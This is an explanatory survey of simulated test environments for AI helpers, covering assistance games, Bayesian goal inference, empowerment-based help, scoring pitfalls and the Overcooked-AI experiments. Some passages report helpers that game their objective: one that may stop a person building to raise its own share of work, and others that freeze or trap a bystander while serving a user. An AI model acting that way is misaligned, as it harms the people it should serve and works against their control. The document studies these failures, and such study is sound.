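# Test environments for AI that learns to help people, from Overcooked to simulated homes

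## How helping differs from coordinating

An AI helper is a program or robot that acts alongside a person and tries to bring about something the person wants. Much of the research on such helpers takes place in simulations, such as a kitchen drawn on a grid, a virtual apartment, a block world like Minecraft, or a physics model of a robot arm beside a bed. Simulation is cheap and safe, and researchers can repeat the same task thousands of times. Each simulated setting, called an environment, determines what every character can see and do, and computes a score. The person in it may be a real participant at a keyboard or a simulated person, which is a program that plays the person's part.

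The word "helping" is used for two different abilities. The first is coordination, which means fitting one's actions to a partner's when both know the shared goal. For example, two cooks who both know that the order is for onion soup have to keep out of each other's way and notice what the other is already doing. The second is helping under goal uncertainty. If only one cook knows what is for dinner, the other has to work out the dish from what the first one does, early enough for the answer to be useful, and without spoiling the food while still guessing. A program can be very good at coordination and very bad at working out goals, so a high kitchen score alone doesn't show which ability produced it.

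### The assistance game

The standard mathematical description of the cook who doesn't know the dish is the assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a two-player game with these parts:

- a set of states s, covering everything in the world that can change, such as where the tomatoes are and whether anyone has chopped them;
- two sets of actions, one for the person (a_H) and one for the helper (a_R, with R for robot);
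- a set Θ of goal parameters, one of which, θ, encodes what this person wants;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a single number that both players receive;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, a random draw from a distribution p(s, θ) sets the first state s and the goal θ. Only the person sees θ. In the version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), both players know the distribution, so the helper begins with some idea of which dishes are common. At every step both players act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward. Together they try to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

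A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy depends on the current state and on θ. The helper's policy depends on the whole history of states and actions, because the current state alone leaves out evidence about the person's goal. For example, a chopped tomato on the counter doesn't show who chopped it or that the person walked past the spinach on the way. The history must exclude rewards, because a helper that saw its score after each move could often infer the goal directly from it. During training, the simulator uses the true θ to compute rewards and adjust the helper's policy, but the policy never takes θ as an input.

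A robot can share a person's reward without sharing their tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot should bring them coffee rather than come to want coffee for itself.

### What remains when the person's behaviour is fixed

Suppose a researcher has specified the probability of each action the person might take, for every state and every goal. The helper can then treat the person as part of the kitchen that changes by rule, like a pot that takes twenty steps to cook, instead of reasoning about a second player. For a given helper action and goal θ, the probability of reaching a particular next state is the sum, over the person's possible actions, of the probability that the person takes that action times the probability that the two actions together lead to that state.

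If the helper could also see θ, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent chooses actions and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Because it can't, the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the helper observes s and the person's actions but not θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describes the same problem as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, all set in the same world. The helper faces one of them in each episode (one run of the task) but cannot see which.

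What it can do is keep a belief b, a probability for each goal, and revise it by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions:

b_new(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) × b(θ)

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a domain called ChefWorld, in which a person may want soup (puréed tomatoes, toasted bread, no spinach) or salad (chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach, toasted bread). Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants salad reaches first for the spinach 60% of the time and otherwise for the tomatoes. Someone who wants soup reaches first for the tomatoes 95% of the time and for the spinach, by mistake, the other 5%. If soup and salad are equally likely at first, a reach for the spinach raises the probability of salad to 0.30/0.325, about 92%. A reach for the tomatoes raises the probability of soup only to 0.475/0.675, about 70%.

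At 70%, the helper has to choose among three options. Toasting the bread is safe because both dishes need toast. Puréeing the tomatoes would advance the soup but ruin the salad. Waiting a step would provide more evidence but take time. A good policy weighs these effects against each other, and this trade-off exists only because the helper is unsure of θ.

If the menu has only one dish, the helper's belief starts at 1 and nothing the person does can change it. Telling the helper θ at the start has the same effect, however long the menu is. Fern and colleagues point out that a helper that knows the goal of a person with a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP over its own actions. If the two could also plan as one, the game would become a single-player MDP over pairs of actions, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, compare to a "hive mind". Real partners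 choose separately, so the difficulty that remains is ordinary coordination, in which each may misjudge what the other is about to do.

### Four things a helper may not know

A helper first has to work out the person's goal, such as whether they want soup or salad. The helper in ChefWorld has this problem, and so did the virtual robot in a cooking study in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Participants had two steps to finish a recipe with three possible ingredients. Each player could make only one ingredient per step, so the person could not succeed alone and had to show the robot the recipe through the same actions they used to cook. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues give the robot a more active part. Their planner steers the person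 towards "critical decision points", states in which different goals call for different next actions, so that whatever the person does there helps reveal their goal.

A helper can know the dish and still not know the person's plan. In the kitchens of *Too many cooks* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), every cook knows that the order is a salad of chopped tomato and chopped lettuce on a plate, but nobody has said who chops what. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four possible allocations, counting the two in which both cooks work on the same vegetable. The order of assembly is also undecided, since the tomato and lettuce can be combined before or after either one reaches the plate. Wang and colleagues have each cook assign a probability to every allocation and update it from the others' movements, which applies the same Bayesian method as before to the division of labour.

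Conventions last longer than plans. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour such that knowing it is enough to coordinate, and gives driving on the right as an example. Another example comes from Overcooked-AI, the simulated kitchen that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In one layout, a long counter separates the onions from the pots, and the cooks can either carry onions all the way round or pass them across the counter. Both methods work, but a cook who waits at the counter for onions that the other is carrying round gets nothing done. Because conventions depend on the partner and rules depend on the task, *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) proposes learning the two separately, much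 as someone who plays basketball with a new friend needn't relearn the game.

The last unknown is what the person is able to do. Sriraman and colleagues imagine a professional kitchen where most chefs can chop and sauté but only some can handle a specialised tool, so the best division of work depends on which chefs are present. A helper can easily confuse a person's abilities with their goal. Someone who leaves the top cupboard shut may not want the plates inside or may not be able to reach them, and the right response is different in each case. The household helper in *Smart Help* (2024) can't observe the person's goal or capability, so it has to estimate both.

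A program can treat all four as hidden variables and update its beliefs about them in the same way, which is probably one reason the literature tends not to distinguish them. But only the goal changes what counts as success. A helper that knows the recipe can judge the finished plate even if it never understood its partner's plan or habits, and in many layouts it could cook the whole dish alone. A helper that doesn't know the recipe can't do this, however well it cooks, because it doesn't know which dish to make.

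### How helpers learn

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, receives reward, and is updated to make the choices that led to more reward more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the usual training loop for an assistance game. The simulator picks a goal at random, a fixed simulated person acts on that goal, and the current helper policy acts without seeing it. After a batch of these episodes, the algorithm updates the helper.

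One way to simulate the person is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict what a human did in each recorded state. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI, cloned their behaviour, and made the clone part of the environment's dynamics. Formally, this is the same as fixing the person's policy in an assistance game. But both players in Overcooked-AI know the goal, so a realistic human model alone does not turn this coordination task into a test of goal inference.

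In self-play, a policy trains without human data, partnered with a copy of itself or, where the roles differ, with a second policy that is also learning. Cross-play pairs policies from separate training runs, and zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training. Partners who learn together in self-play can settle on private signals. Carroll and colleagues recall agents for the card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. When the helper doesn't know the person's goal, such codes can also convey that goal. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue and a red button and a robot that fetches a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for red is an equilibrium if both expect it. A helper trained in self-play could therefore infer its training partner's goal every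 time from a code that no new partner uses.

### From hidden goals to repeated games

Fern and colleagues called their 2014 model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person picks a goal from a finite set, such as dishes to cook or computer folders to open, and then the person and the helper take turns acting, though the helper may do nothing. The model includes the person's policy, which need not be optimal. Fern and colleagues proved that finding good help is PSPACE-complete, even in a world without chance events, which in practice rules out a method that is efficient in every case. They also noted that the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the helper to use the information.

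In that model, the person is part of the environment. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the person as a player, which gave the person a reason to teach the robot. In their office-supplies example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ, and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this at face value, and that thought every θ equally likely beforehand, now expects θ to be about 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The reward doesn't include teaching, but teaching increases it because the robot is watching.

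Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed how to compute the best pair of policies. They imagine a coordinator who gives both players their policies before the person learns θ. Since θ is the only private information, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, which is far easier to solve than the general problem of two agents with private observations. However, a real user may not know the policy this method assigns them. Fixing the person's policy instead finds the best helper for that particular person.

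Fisac and colleagues relaxed that assumption a year later. They modeled the person as noisily rational, meaning more likely to choose better actions but not certain to choose the best one. The robot treats each action as a possible hint about what the person wants. In their soup example, the person waits for one turn, and the robot infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added spinach.

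Most of this work assumes that both players can see the whole world and that only the goal is hidden from the helper. *NOPA* (2023) makes this assumption for home assistants and notes that it is common. *Observation Interference* (2024) drops it and studies games in which the world is only partly visible.

Two formal papers from 2026 examine when the problem becomes tractable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which one well-chosen action reveals the person's goal. In their block-building example, the first of two target shapes requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows the side or the top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot believes this with probability b. If the robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, a block at the side can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.25, the new probability is at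 most 0.4, so the robot keeps building the second shape. A robot that expects hints would conclude from the same block that the person wants the first shape, since someone who wanted the second would have used the top. Critics had objected that such a robot relies on the user intending to hint. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is in any case more responsive to what the user does, which leaves the user more control.

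In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the pair play many rounds, with a goal that may change from one round to the next. Here the helper does see the reward after each round, and both sides learn as they go. In the long run, their algorithms earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

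The test environments differ mainly in where they put θ.

| Environment | Setting | Who knows the goal | How the helper learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI, by Carroll and colleagues | Grid kitchen, onion soup | Both | Known from the start |
| Overcooked variants with a hidden recipe | Grid kitchen, several recipes | One player | From that player's actions |
| Watch-And-Help | Virtual apartment | The person | From one demonstration, before helping begins |
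| Online Watch-And-Help, in *NOPA* | Virtual apartment | The person | From the person's actions, while helping |
| *Smart Help* | Virtual household | The person | From the person's behaviour, along with their abilities |
| IGLU | Minecraft-like block world | The person | From instructions in words |
| Minecraft Building Assistance Game, by Laidlaw and colleagues | Block world, houses | The person | From the blocks the person places and breaks |
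| Assistive Gym | Physical care by a robot | Both | The task is set before training |
| Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR | Simulated homes | Both | The helper is given the task |

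## How to check that a test requires goal inference

A helper can sometimes pass a test without inferring the person's goal, even when the goal is hidden from it. A high score is evidence of goal inference only if the test meets four conditions: only the person knows the goal, no single action serves all the likely goals, the person's behaviour reveals the goal early enough for the helper to act on it, and the test penalises wrong help.

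### The four properties

If the helper already knows the goal, a high score is evidence only of planning and coordination. The goal can leak in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if everyone in the training set wants the same thing, the helper can learn that goal without ever seeing its rewards. A helper's label can also be misleading. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of helper in a small grid world and calls one of them "Goal Inference", but according to the paper's appendix, that helper's observations include the user's goal, so it doesn't need to infer it.

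A helper can also do well by doing work that every goal requires. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, a helper and a person build a house whose plan only the person can see. Digging the foundation takes very little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations takes a lot. The researchers wanted this range, but if a test consists mostly of work like digging the foundation, a high score doesn't show that the helper can infer the person's goal.

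The person's behaviour has to reveal the goal while there is still something left to help with. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure this with worst case distinctiveness, for a person who always takes a shortest route. It is the largest number of steps the person can take towards one goal while still on a shortest route to another. In their example, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the measure is 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

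To compute the measure, Keren and colleagues imagine two passengers, one walking to each gate, and count each step they take together as slightly shorter. The reduction is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the joint plan with the shortest total distance keeps them together for as long as their shortest routes allow. With more than two goals, the measure is the largest value over all pairs.

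Real people don't always take the shortest route, though. When Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) let passengers stray from it by up to two steps, the number of steps a passenger could take without revealing the goal rose to 6. The single barrier no longer reduced that number, and it took three barriers to bring it back to 0. A test designer can compare this number with the length of the task. If someone can take six steps of a seven-step task without revealing the goal, an AI that scores well is probably not inferring the goal, and may just be guessing the most common one.

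Some goals produce the same observable behaviour, so an assistant can never tell them apart by watching. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that if a hundred goals produce only two observable kinds of behaviour, watching can supply at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Telling a hundred equally likely goals apart takes between six and seven bits.

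Wrong help has to lower the score. Otherwise the helper can bring everything in the cupboard, and a high score shows only that it is quick. The test can deduct points directly, as in the Minecraft game, where a wrong block loses a point. Wrong help can also waste time or remove an option, as when the helper purées tomatoes that someone wanted for a salad, but the score has to reflect those losses. A test that counts only the steps until the plate reaches the table doesn't penalize the helper for leaving eleven other things there.

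### Comparison helpers and scores

A single score can't show whether a test has these properties, but the scores of a few deliberately limited helpers can.

An idle helper does nothing, so the person does about as well as they would alone. A random-goal helper picks one of the possible goals at the start and pursues it whatever the person does. A most-likely-goal helper acts on the most probable goal as if it were certain. If its probabilities come only from how common each goal is, its results show how well a helper can do without inferring the goal from the person's actions. The version in *NOPA* is more capable because a neural network re-estimates the probabilities at every step. Comparing that version with a helper that weighs several possible goals shows the benefit of accounting for uncertainty.

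A goal-blind helper is one whose behaviour doesn't depend on the person's goal. The idle and random-goal helpers both qualify, but they are weak baselines. The baseline to beat is the best goal-blind helper, which does whatever works best on average across all the goals. A told-goal helper, which receives the true goal at the start, provides an upper reference if it plans at least as well as the helper under test.

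The gap between the best goal-blind helper and the told-goal helper is what knowing the goal is worth in that environment. If the gap is close to zero, the test doesn't measure goal inference, however hard the task is. If there is a real gap, the share of it that a helper recovers is:

(steps with goal-blind helper − steps with this helper) / (steps with goal-blind helper − steps with told-goal helper)

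One way researchers score help is speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with the helper, minus one. A speedup of 1 means the task took half as many steps with the helper, and a negative speedup means the helper slowed the person down.

Human actions saved is the number of actions the person takes alone minus the number they take with the helper. This number means little if the pair leaves more of the task unfinished, so Laidlaw and colleagues report completion beside the person's action count. They also report the share of work done by the helper, which in their game is the percentage of the goal house that the helper built. They warn that a helper rewarded only for its own actions may learn to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself, which would also raise its share.

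A measure of how accurately the helper infers the goal needs to give partial credit. *NOPA* describes each goal as a set of predicates, which are checkable statements such as "two plates are on the table", and uses the F1 score, which combines the fraction of inferred predicates that are correct with the fraction of true predicates that the helper found. Suppose the person wants a plate, a fork and a glass on the table, and the helper infers a plate, a fork, an apple and a pudding. Two of the helper's four predicates are correct, and it found two of the three true ones, so its F1 score is 0.57.

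Accuracy in inferring the goal is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the helper helped, because a helper may identify the goal perfectly just as the person finishes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a starker example with two possible goals. With a working interface, the person gets what they want 90% of the time, and an observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the two outcomes, the person never gets what they want, but the observer still learns 0.9 bits.

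### A plate or a glass

In a small example with invented numbers, a person wants either a plate or a glass from another room, with equal probability, and needs 12 steps to get it alone. The pair needs 6 steps if the helper fetches the right object and 14 if it fetches the wrong one, because the person then has to deal with the unwanted object first. If the helper watches until it can tell which object the person wants, they need 8 steps.

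| Helper | Steps if plate | Steps if glass | Average steps | Average of the two speedups | Speedup of the average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fetches the plate | 6 | 14 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Watches first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Told the goal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that guesses the goal averages 10 steps, compared with 6 for an agent that knows it, so knowing the goal saves 4 steps. An agent that watches the person saves 2 steps, or half as many.

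The two speedup columns give different results for the guesser. A right guess has a speedup of 12/6 − 1 = 1, and a wrong guess has 12/14 − 1 = −0.14. Their average is 0.43, which looks almost as good as watching. But the speedup calculated from the guesser's average episode length is only 12/10 − 1 = 0.20. Averaging the speedups favors guessing because the step count is in the denominator, so short episodes raise the average more than long ones lower it. This can reverse a ranking. If watching took 8.5 steps, its speedup would be 0.41, below the guesser's 0.43, although the person would wait 1.5 steps longer on average with the guesser. *NOPA* averages speedups across episodes, and other benchmarks may too. Reporting the average number of steps as well would remove the problem.

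Base rates matter as much as averaging. If 80% of people want the plate, a helper that always fetches it averages 7.6 steps and beats the helper that watches. In this kitchen, watching is the better strategy only if neither object is wanted more than 75% of the time.

If both objects were in the same cupboard, and opening it cut either task to 7 steps, a goal-blind helper could open it immediately. Its speedup would be 0.71, higher than the watching helper's 0.50 in the original kitchen, even though it has learned nothing about the person. A told-goal helper would still need 6 steps, so the gap between the goal-blind and told-goal helpers would shrink from 4 steps to 1. If episode lengths varied as much as before, detecting a given fraction of that gap would take about sixteen times as many episodes.

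### Helping by keeping options open

Opening the shared cupboard helps because it leaves the person free to take either object. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), turned this idea into a general method. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. For a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state after them, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions carry about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a world without chance events, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight places has three bits of empowerment, and someone locked in a cupboard has none. Du and colleagues picture a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person and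 two lead to the same place, so opening all four adds nothing over opening two.

The method was tested on a simulated person trapped in a grid by blocks that only the helper could move. In the harder layout, four blocks surrounded the person at the centre. A helper that was told the goal got the person there in 1.9 steps on average. A helper that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, took 2.6 steps. Neither ever failed. When the helper treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded in only half of the 100 trials. It failed when it moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, so the two stayed stuck.

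The empowerment helper, which has no estimate of the goal, succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Knowing the goal therefore cannot improve the success rate in this layout, but it saves almost three steps. The step counts exclude failed trials, so the helper that failed half the time appears faster, at 2.3 steps, than the goal-inferring helper, which never failed.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site. A copilot program that couldn't see the site could override the player's controls. Adding a rough estimate of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly by steadying the craft, which helps wherever the player wants to land. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot hovered and prevented any landing, because a craft in the air has more options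 than one on the ground.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger environments. It measures empowerment under the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. A program learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action, and the helper earns reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. In one cramped Overcooked kitchen, with a partner trained to imitate human play, this helper scored 91, compared with 69 for a helper that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the reward.

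That is a good result for the method but weak evidence about goal inference. The order in this kitchen is always soup, and the random helper beat the one that tried to infer the reward. The comparison also doesn't include a helper that was told the goal, so it doesn't show how much knowing about the soup would have helped. Myers and colleagues didn't test with real people either.

Over long enough horizons, effective empowerment provably gives a lower bound on the reward the person earns on average. But the proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, while real wishes are concentrated on fewer states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven irrelevant switches and three time steps, in which the helper must choose whether the switches or the routes to the goals respond to the person. With the switches, the person has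 eight options at each step (flip one of the seven or leave them alone), which gives 3 bits per step and 9 bits in total. With the routes, the person reaches one of four goals at one of three times or reaches none, so there are 13 possible histories, which give only 3.7 bits. A helper that maximizes empowerment therefore picks the switches, and the person can't reach any goal.

Houses contain many irrelevant switches, which may be part of why an empowerment helper produced little speedup in *NOPA*'s household tasks. Myers and colleagues raise a related worry about choices that close off other choices. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but people wouldn't want a helper to discourage them from having one for that reason.

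Empowerment seems to work better when the helper has good evidence about which choices matter. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. A language model scored code that people had written, and the assistant learned to supply the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. However, the assistant isn't strictly goal-blind, because it reads the code so far, and what counts as predictable depends on what the programmer has begun to build.

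### When help for one person costs another

A helper that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't arrange their own work. To study this, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of five-by-five grid worlds with a user, a bystander and a helper that serves only the user. The user and the bystander walk to their own goals, and boxes block their way. They say the helper disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over an episode than with a helper that acts at random.

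They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of helper and trained each kind with two objectives. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the helper can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Helps the user reach a known goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
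| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% in the right-hand column, labelled "Goal Inference", comes from a helper that was told the goal, so it isn't evidence about the effects of inferring goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that this helper freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements interfere with the user's progress. The empowerment helper gains less from freezing the bystander, because it already estimates the user's options as if the bystander moved at random. But it did harm in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

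These numbers depend on using a random helper as the reference. In another layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained helper leaves the box where it is. A random helper would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it counts as disempowerment, though it would count as no change if the reference were an idle helper.

The usual scores, speedup and human actions saved, would not detect any of this because they concern only the person whose goal counts. Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the helper's objective, with equal weight. They used 110 further layouts, and in 106 of them a helper that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached their own goals significantly less often. Equal weights are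 only one option, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead uses axioms to derive a way to combine several people's power, as social choice theory does with votes. Its working hypothesis is that an AI system can be both useful and safe without forming any beliefs about what people want.

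## Overcooked-AI: a shared goal that both players know

Overcooked-AI is one of the most popular test environments for cooperative AI, and much of the work on it aims to build AI that can work with people. Its menu has only one dish, so a helper never has to work out what the person wants, and the hard part is coordinating with the other cook.

### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll and colleagues simplified the commercial cooking video game Overcooked. In their version, two cooks move around a grid with counters, pots, a serving area, and dispensers that never run out of onions or plates. At every step, each cook chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or interact with the tile in front. Interacting can mean taking an onion from a dispenser or dropping it into a pot.

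A soup needs three onions and 20 steps of cooking. One of the cooks must then put it on a plate and carry it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the pair served ten soups.

The cooks have to coordinate on two levels, which *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) separates. They have to divide the subtasks, so that they don't both fetch a plate when only one soup is cooking. They also have to avoid bumping into each other. The five standard layouts differ in which of these is harder:

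- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area. One is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup, so they do best if each plays to that strength.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a central counter. The cooks have to travel between opposite corners without meeting head-on.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so they can't collide, but neither can serve a soup without the other.
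- Counter Circuit, the layout mentioned earlier, is a larger loop around a long counter. New players may not think of passing onions across it.

In every layout except Forced Coordination, one cook can make soup alone, so the score also reflects each player's individual skill.

### Why the kitchen tests coordination

Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, and the reward is the same in every game. Overcooked-AI therefore doesn't meet the first condition for a test of goal inference, which is that only the person knows the goal. A helper that is told the goal does no better than the best helper that isn't.

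The other three conditions fail as a result. Every onion in a pot serves the only goal, the person's movements carry no information about which dish they want, and the helper can't cook the wrong one. The helper can still lose points by misjudging its partner's plan, for example by blocking a corridor or fetching something nobody needs.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of such a mistake. A person is standing near the plates and a finished soup, while the helper faces a second pot that isn't full yet. Given the layout, the best division of work is for the person to add an onion and the helper to serve the soup. But the person seems about to pick up a plate. A helper that expects the person to make the best choice will keep heading towards its own plates, and both cooks will fetch a plate for the same soup.

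The helper has to infer something from the person's behaviour to avoid this, and one could call the plate a small goal. But a wrong guess wastes only a few steps, because the spare plate can be used for the next soup. The helper still knows throughout that more soup is better.

Partners who have trained together may not need to infer even this much. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that in games with a fixed starting state and no randomness in their rules, each player can do as well as possible knowing only the step number and which player they are. The original kitchens are like this, so two cooks could in principle play a perfect game from a memorized script without looking at each other, but the script would be useless with a partner who had learned a different one.

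### The original experiment

By 2019, self-play and related methods had produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues argued that a program can safely expect perfect play from an opponent, but that expecting it from a partner is risky. They illustrated this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays well. If the partner makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst possible result.

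To test this in the kitchen, the researchers needed simulated people. They recruited pairs of online workers to play games of about 1,200 steps, then discarded incomplete and very weak games, which left 12 to 17 per layout. They split each layout's games at random into two groups and used behaviour cloning to train a simulated person on each. One served as a training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for a new person during testing.

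The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones also played considerably worse than an average person.

The experiment compared several partners for the human proxy:

- an agent trained in self-play;
- an agent from a population of three that trained with one another;
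- the first clone itself;
- a helper trained by reinforcement learning to play with the first clone.

To show roughly how well a helper could do, they also trained one with the human proxy itself. It is like a told-goal helper, except that its advantage is knowing the partner rather than the goal.

On most layouts, a helper trained with a competent clone from the start unexpectedly never learned to cook well and let the clone earn the points. The researchers therefore first trained the helper with a copy of itself (self-play), then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

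Carroll and colleagues' bar charts show simulated scores averaged over 100 games for each of five training runs. The self-play and population agents did very well with their own partners but much worse with the human proxy. They struggled even to match the first clone, which only imitated people. The helper trained with that clone did better and came closer to the upper reference. A trial with 60 real players showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

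The researchers also watched the games to see what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it for a soup while their partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually expected everyone to go round in one direction, and kept colliding with a partner who went the other way until the partner gave in. The helper trained with the clone could use either pot and often adapted to its partner's route.

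These failures involve conventions and plans, as expected when both cooks know the goal. However, the simulated comparison gives an unfair advantage to the helper trained with the clone. The same method produced its training partner and its test partner from games by the same pool of players, so the two partners were probably more like each other than like a new person. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this.

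Later researchers kept using the clones. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a new method with them, but only in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. Earlier work had found that the clones play about as well as an average person in these three layouts. The new method scored about 20% higher than the 2019 method in Cramped Room and only slightly higher in Coordination Ring.

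### Unfamiliar states

The 2019 results might also be explained by the variety of situations a helper sees in training. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the helper to more situations, which could help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, for two reasons. Training in a population should also broaden an agent's experience, yet the population agents failed too. And a planning program, which can work out what to do from any state, also scored much lower when paired with the human proxy. Part of the reason seemed to be that it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible, while the proxy was much slower.

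Gessler and colleagues took the idea more seriously after playing with the agents that Carroll's team had put online. Even in Cramped Room, they could stop an agent from making progress by leaving plates on several counters. The agent still had everything it needed to make soup, but it would stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up an onion.

They used a toy game to show how this can look like a coordination problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't have to agree on anything. But Bobs trained in self-play failed with new Alices, because they had learned only about the buttons their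 own partner usually pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every Alice.

In the kitchen, they trained ten agents separately in ordinary self-play and another ten with a wider range of starting states. The second group trained in ten rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers had all the agents play with one another and saved every tenth state from those games. Each agent then resumed training with a copy of itself, but every game began from a randomly chosen saved state, such as the middle of a game between two other agents. The agents didn't learn from the games they played with one another, so they couldn't develop shared conventions that way. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

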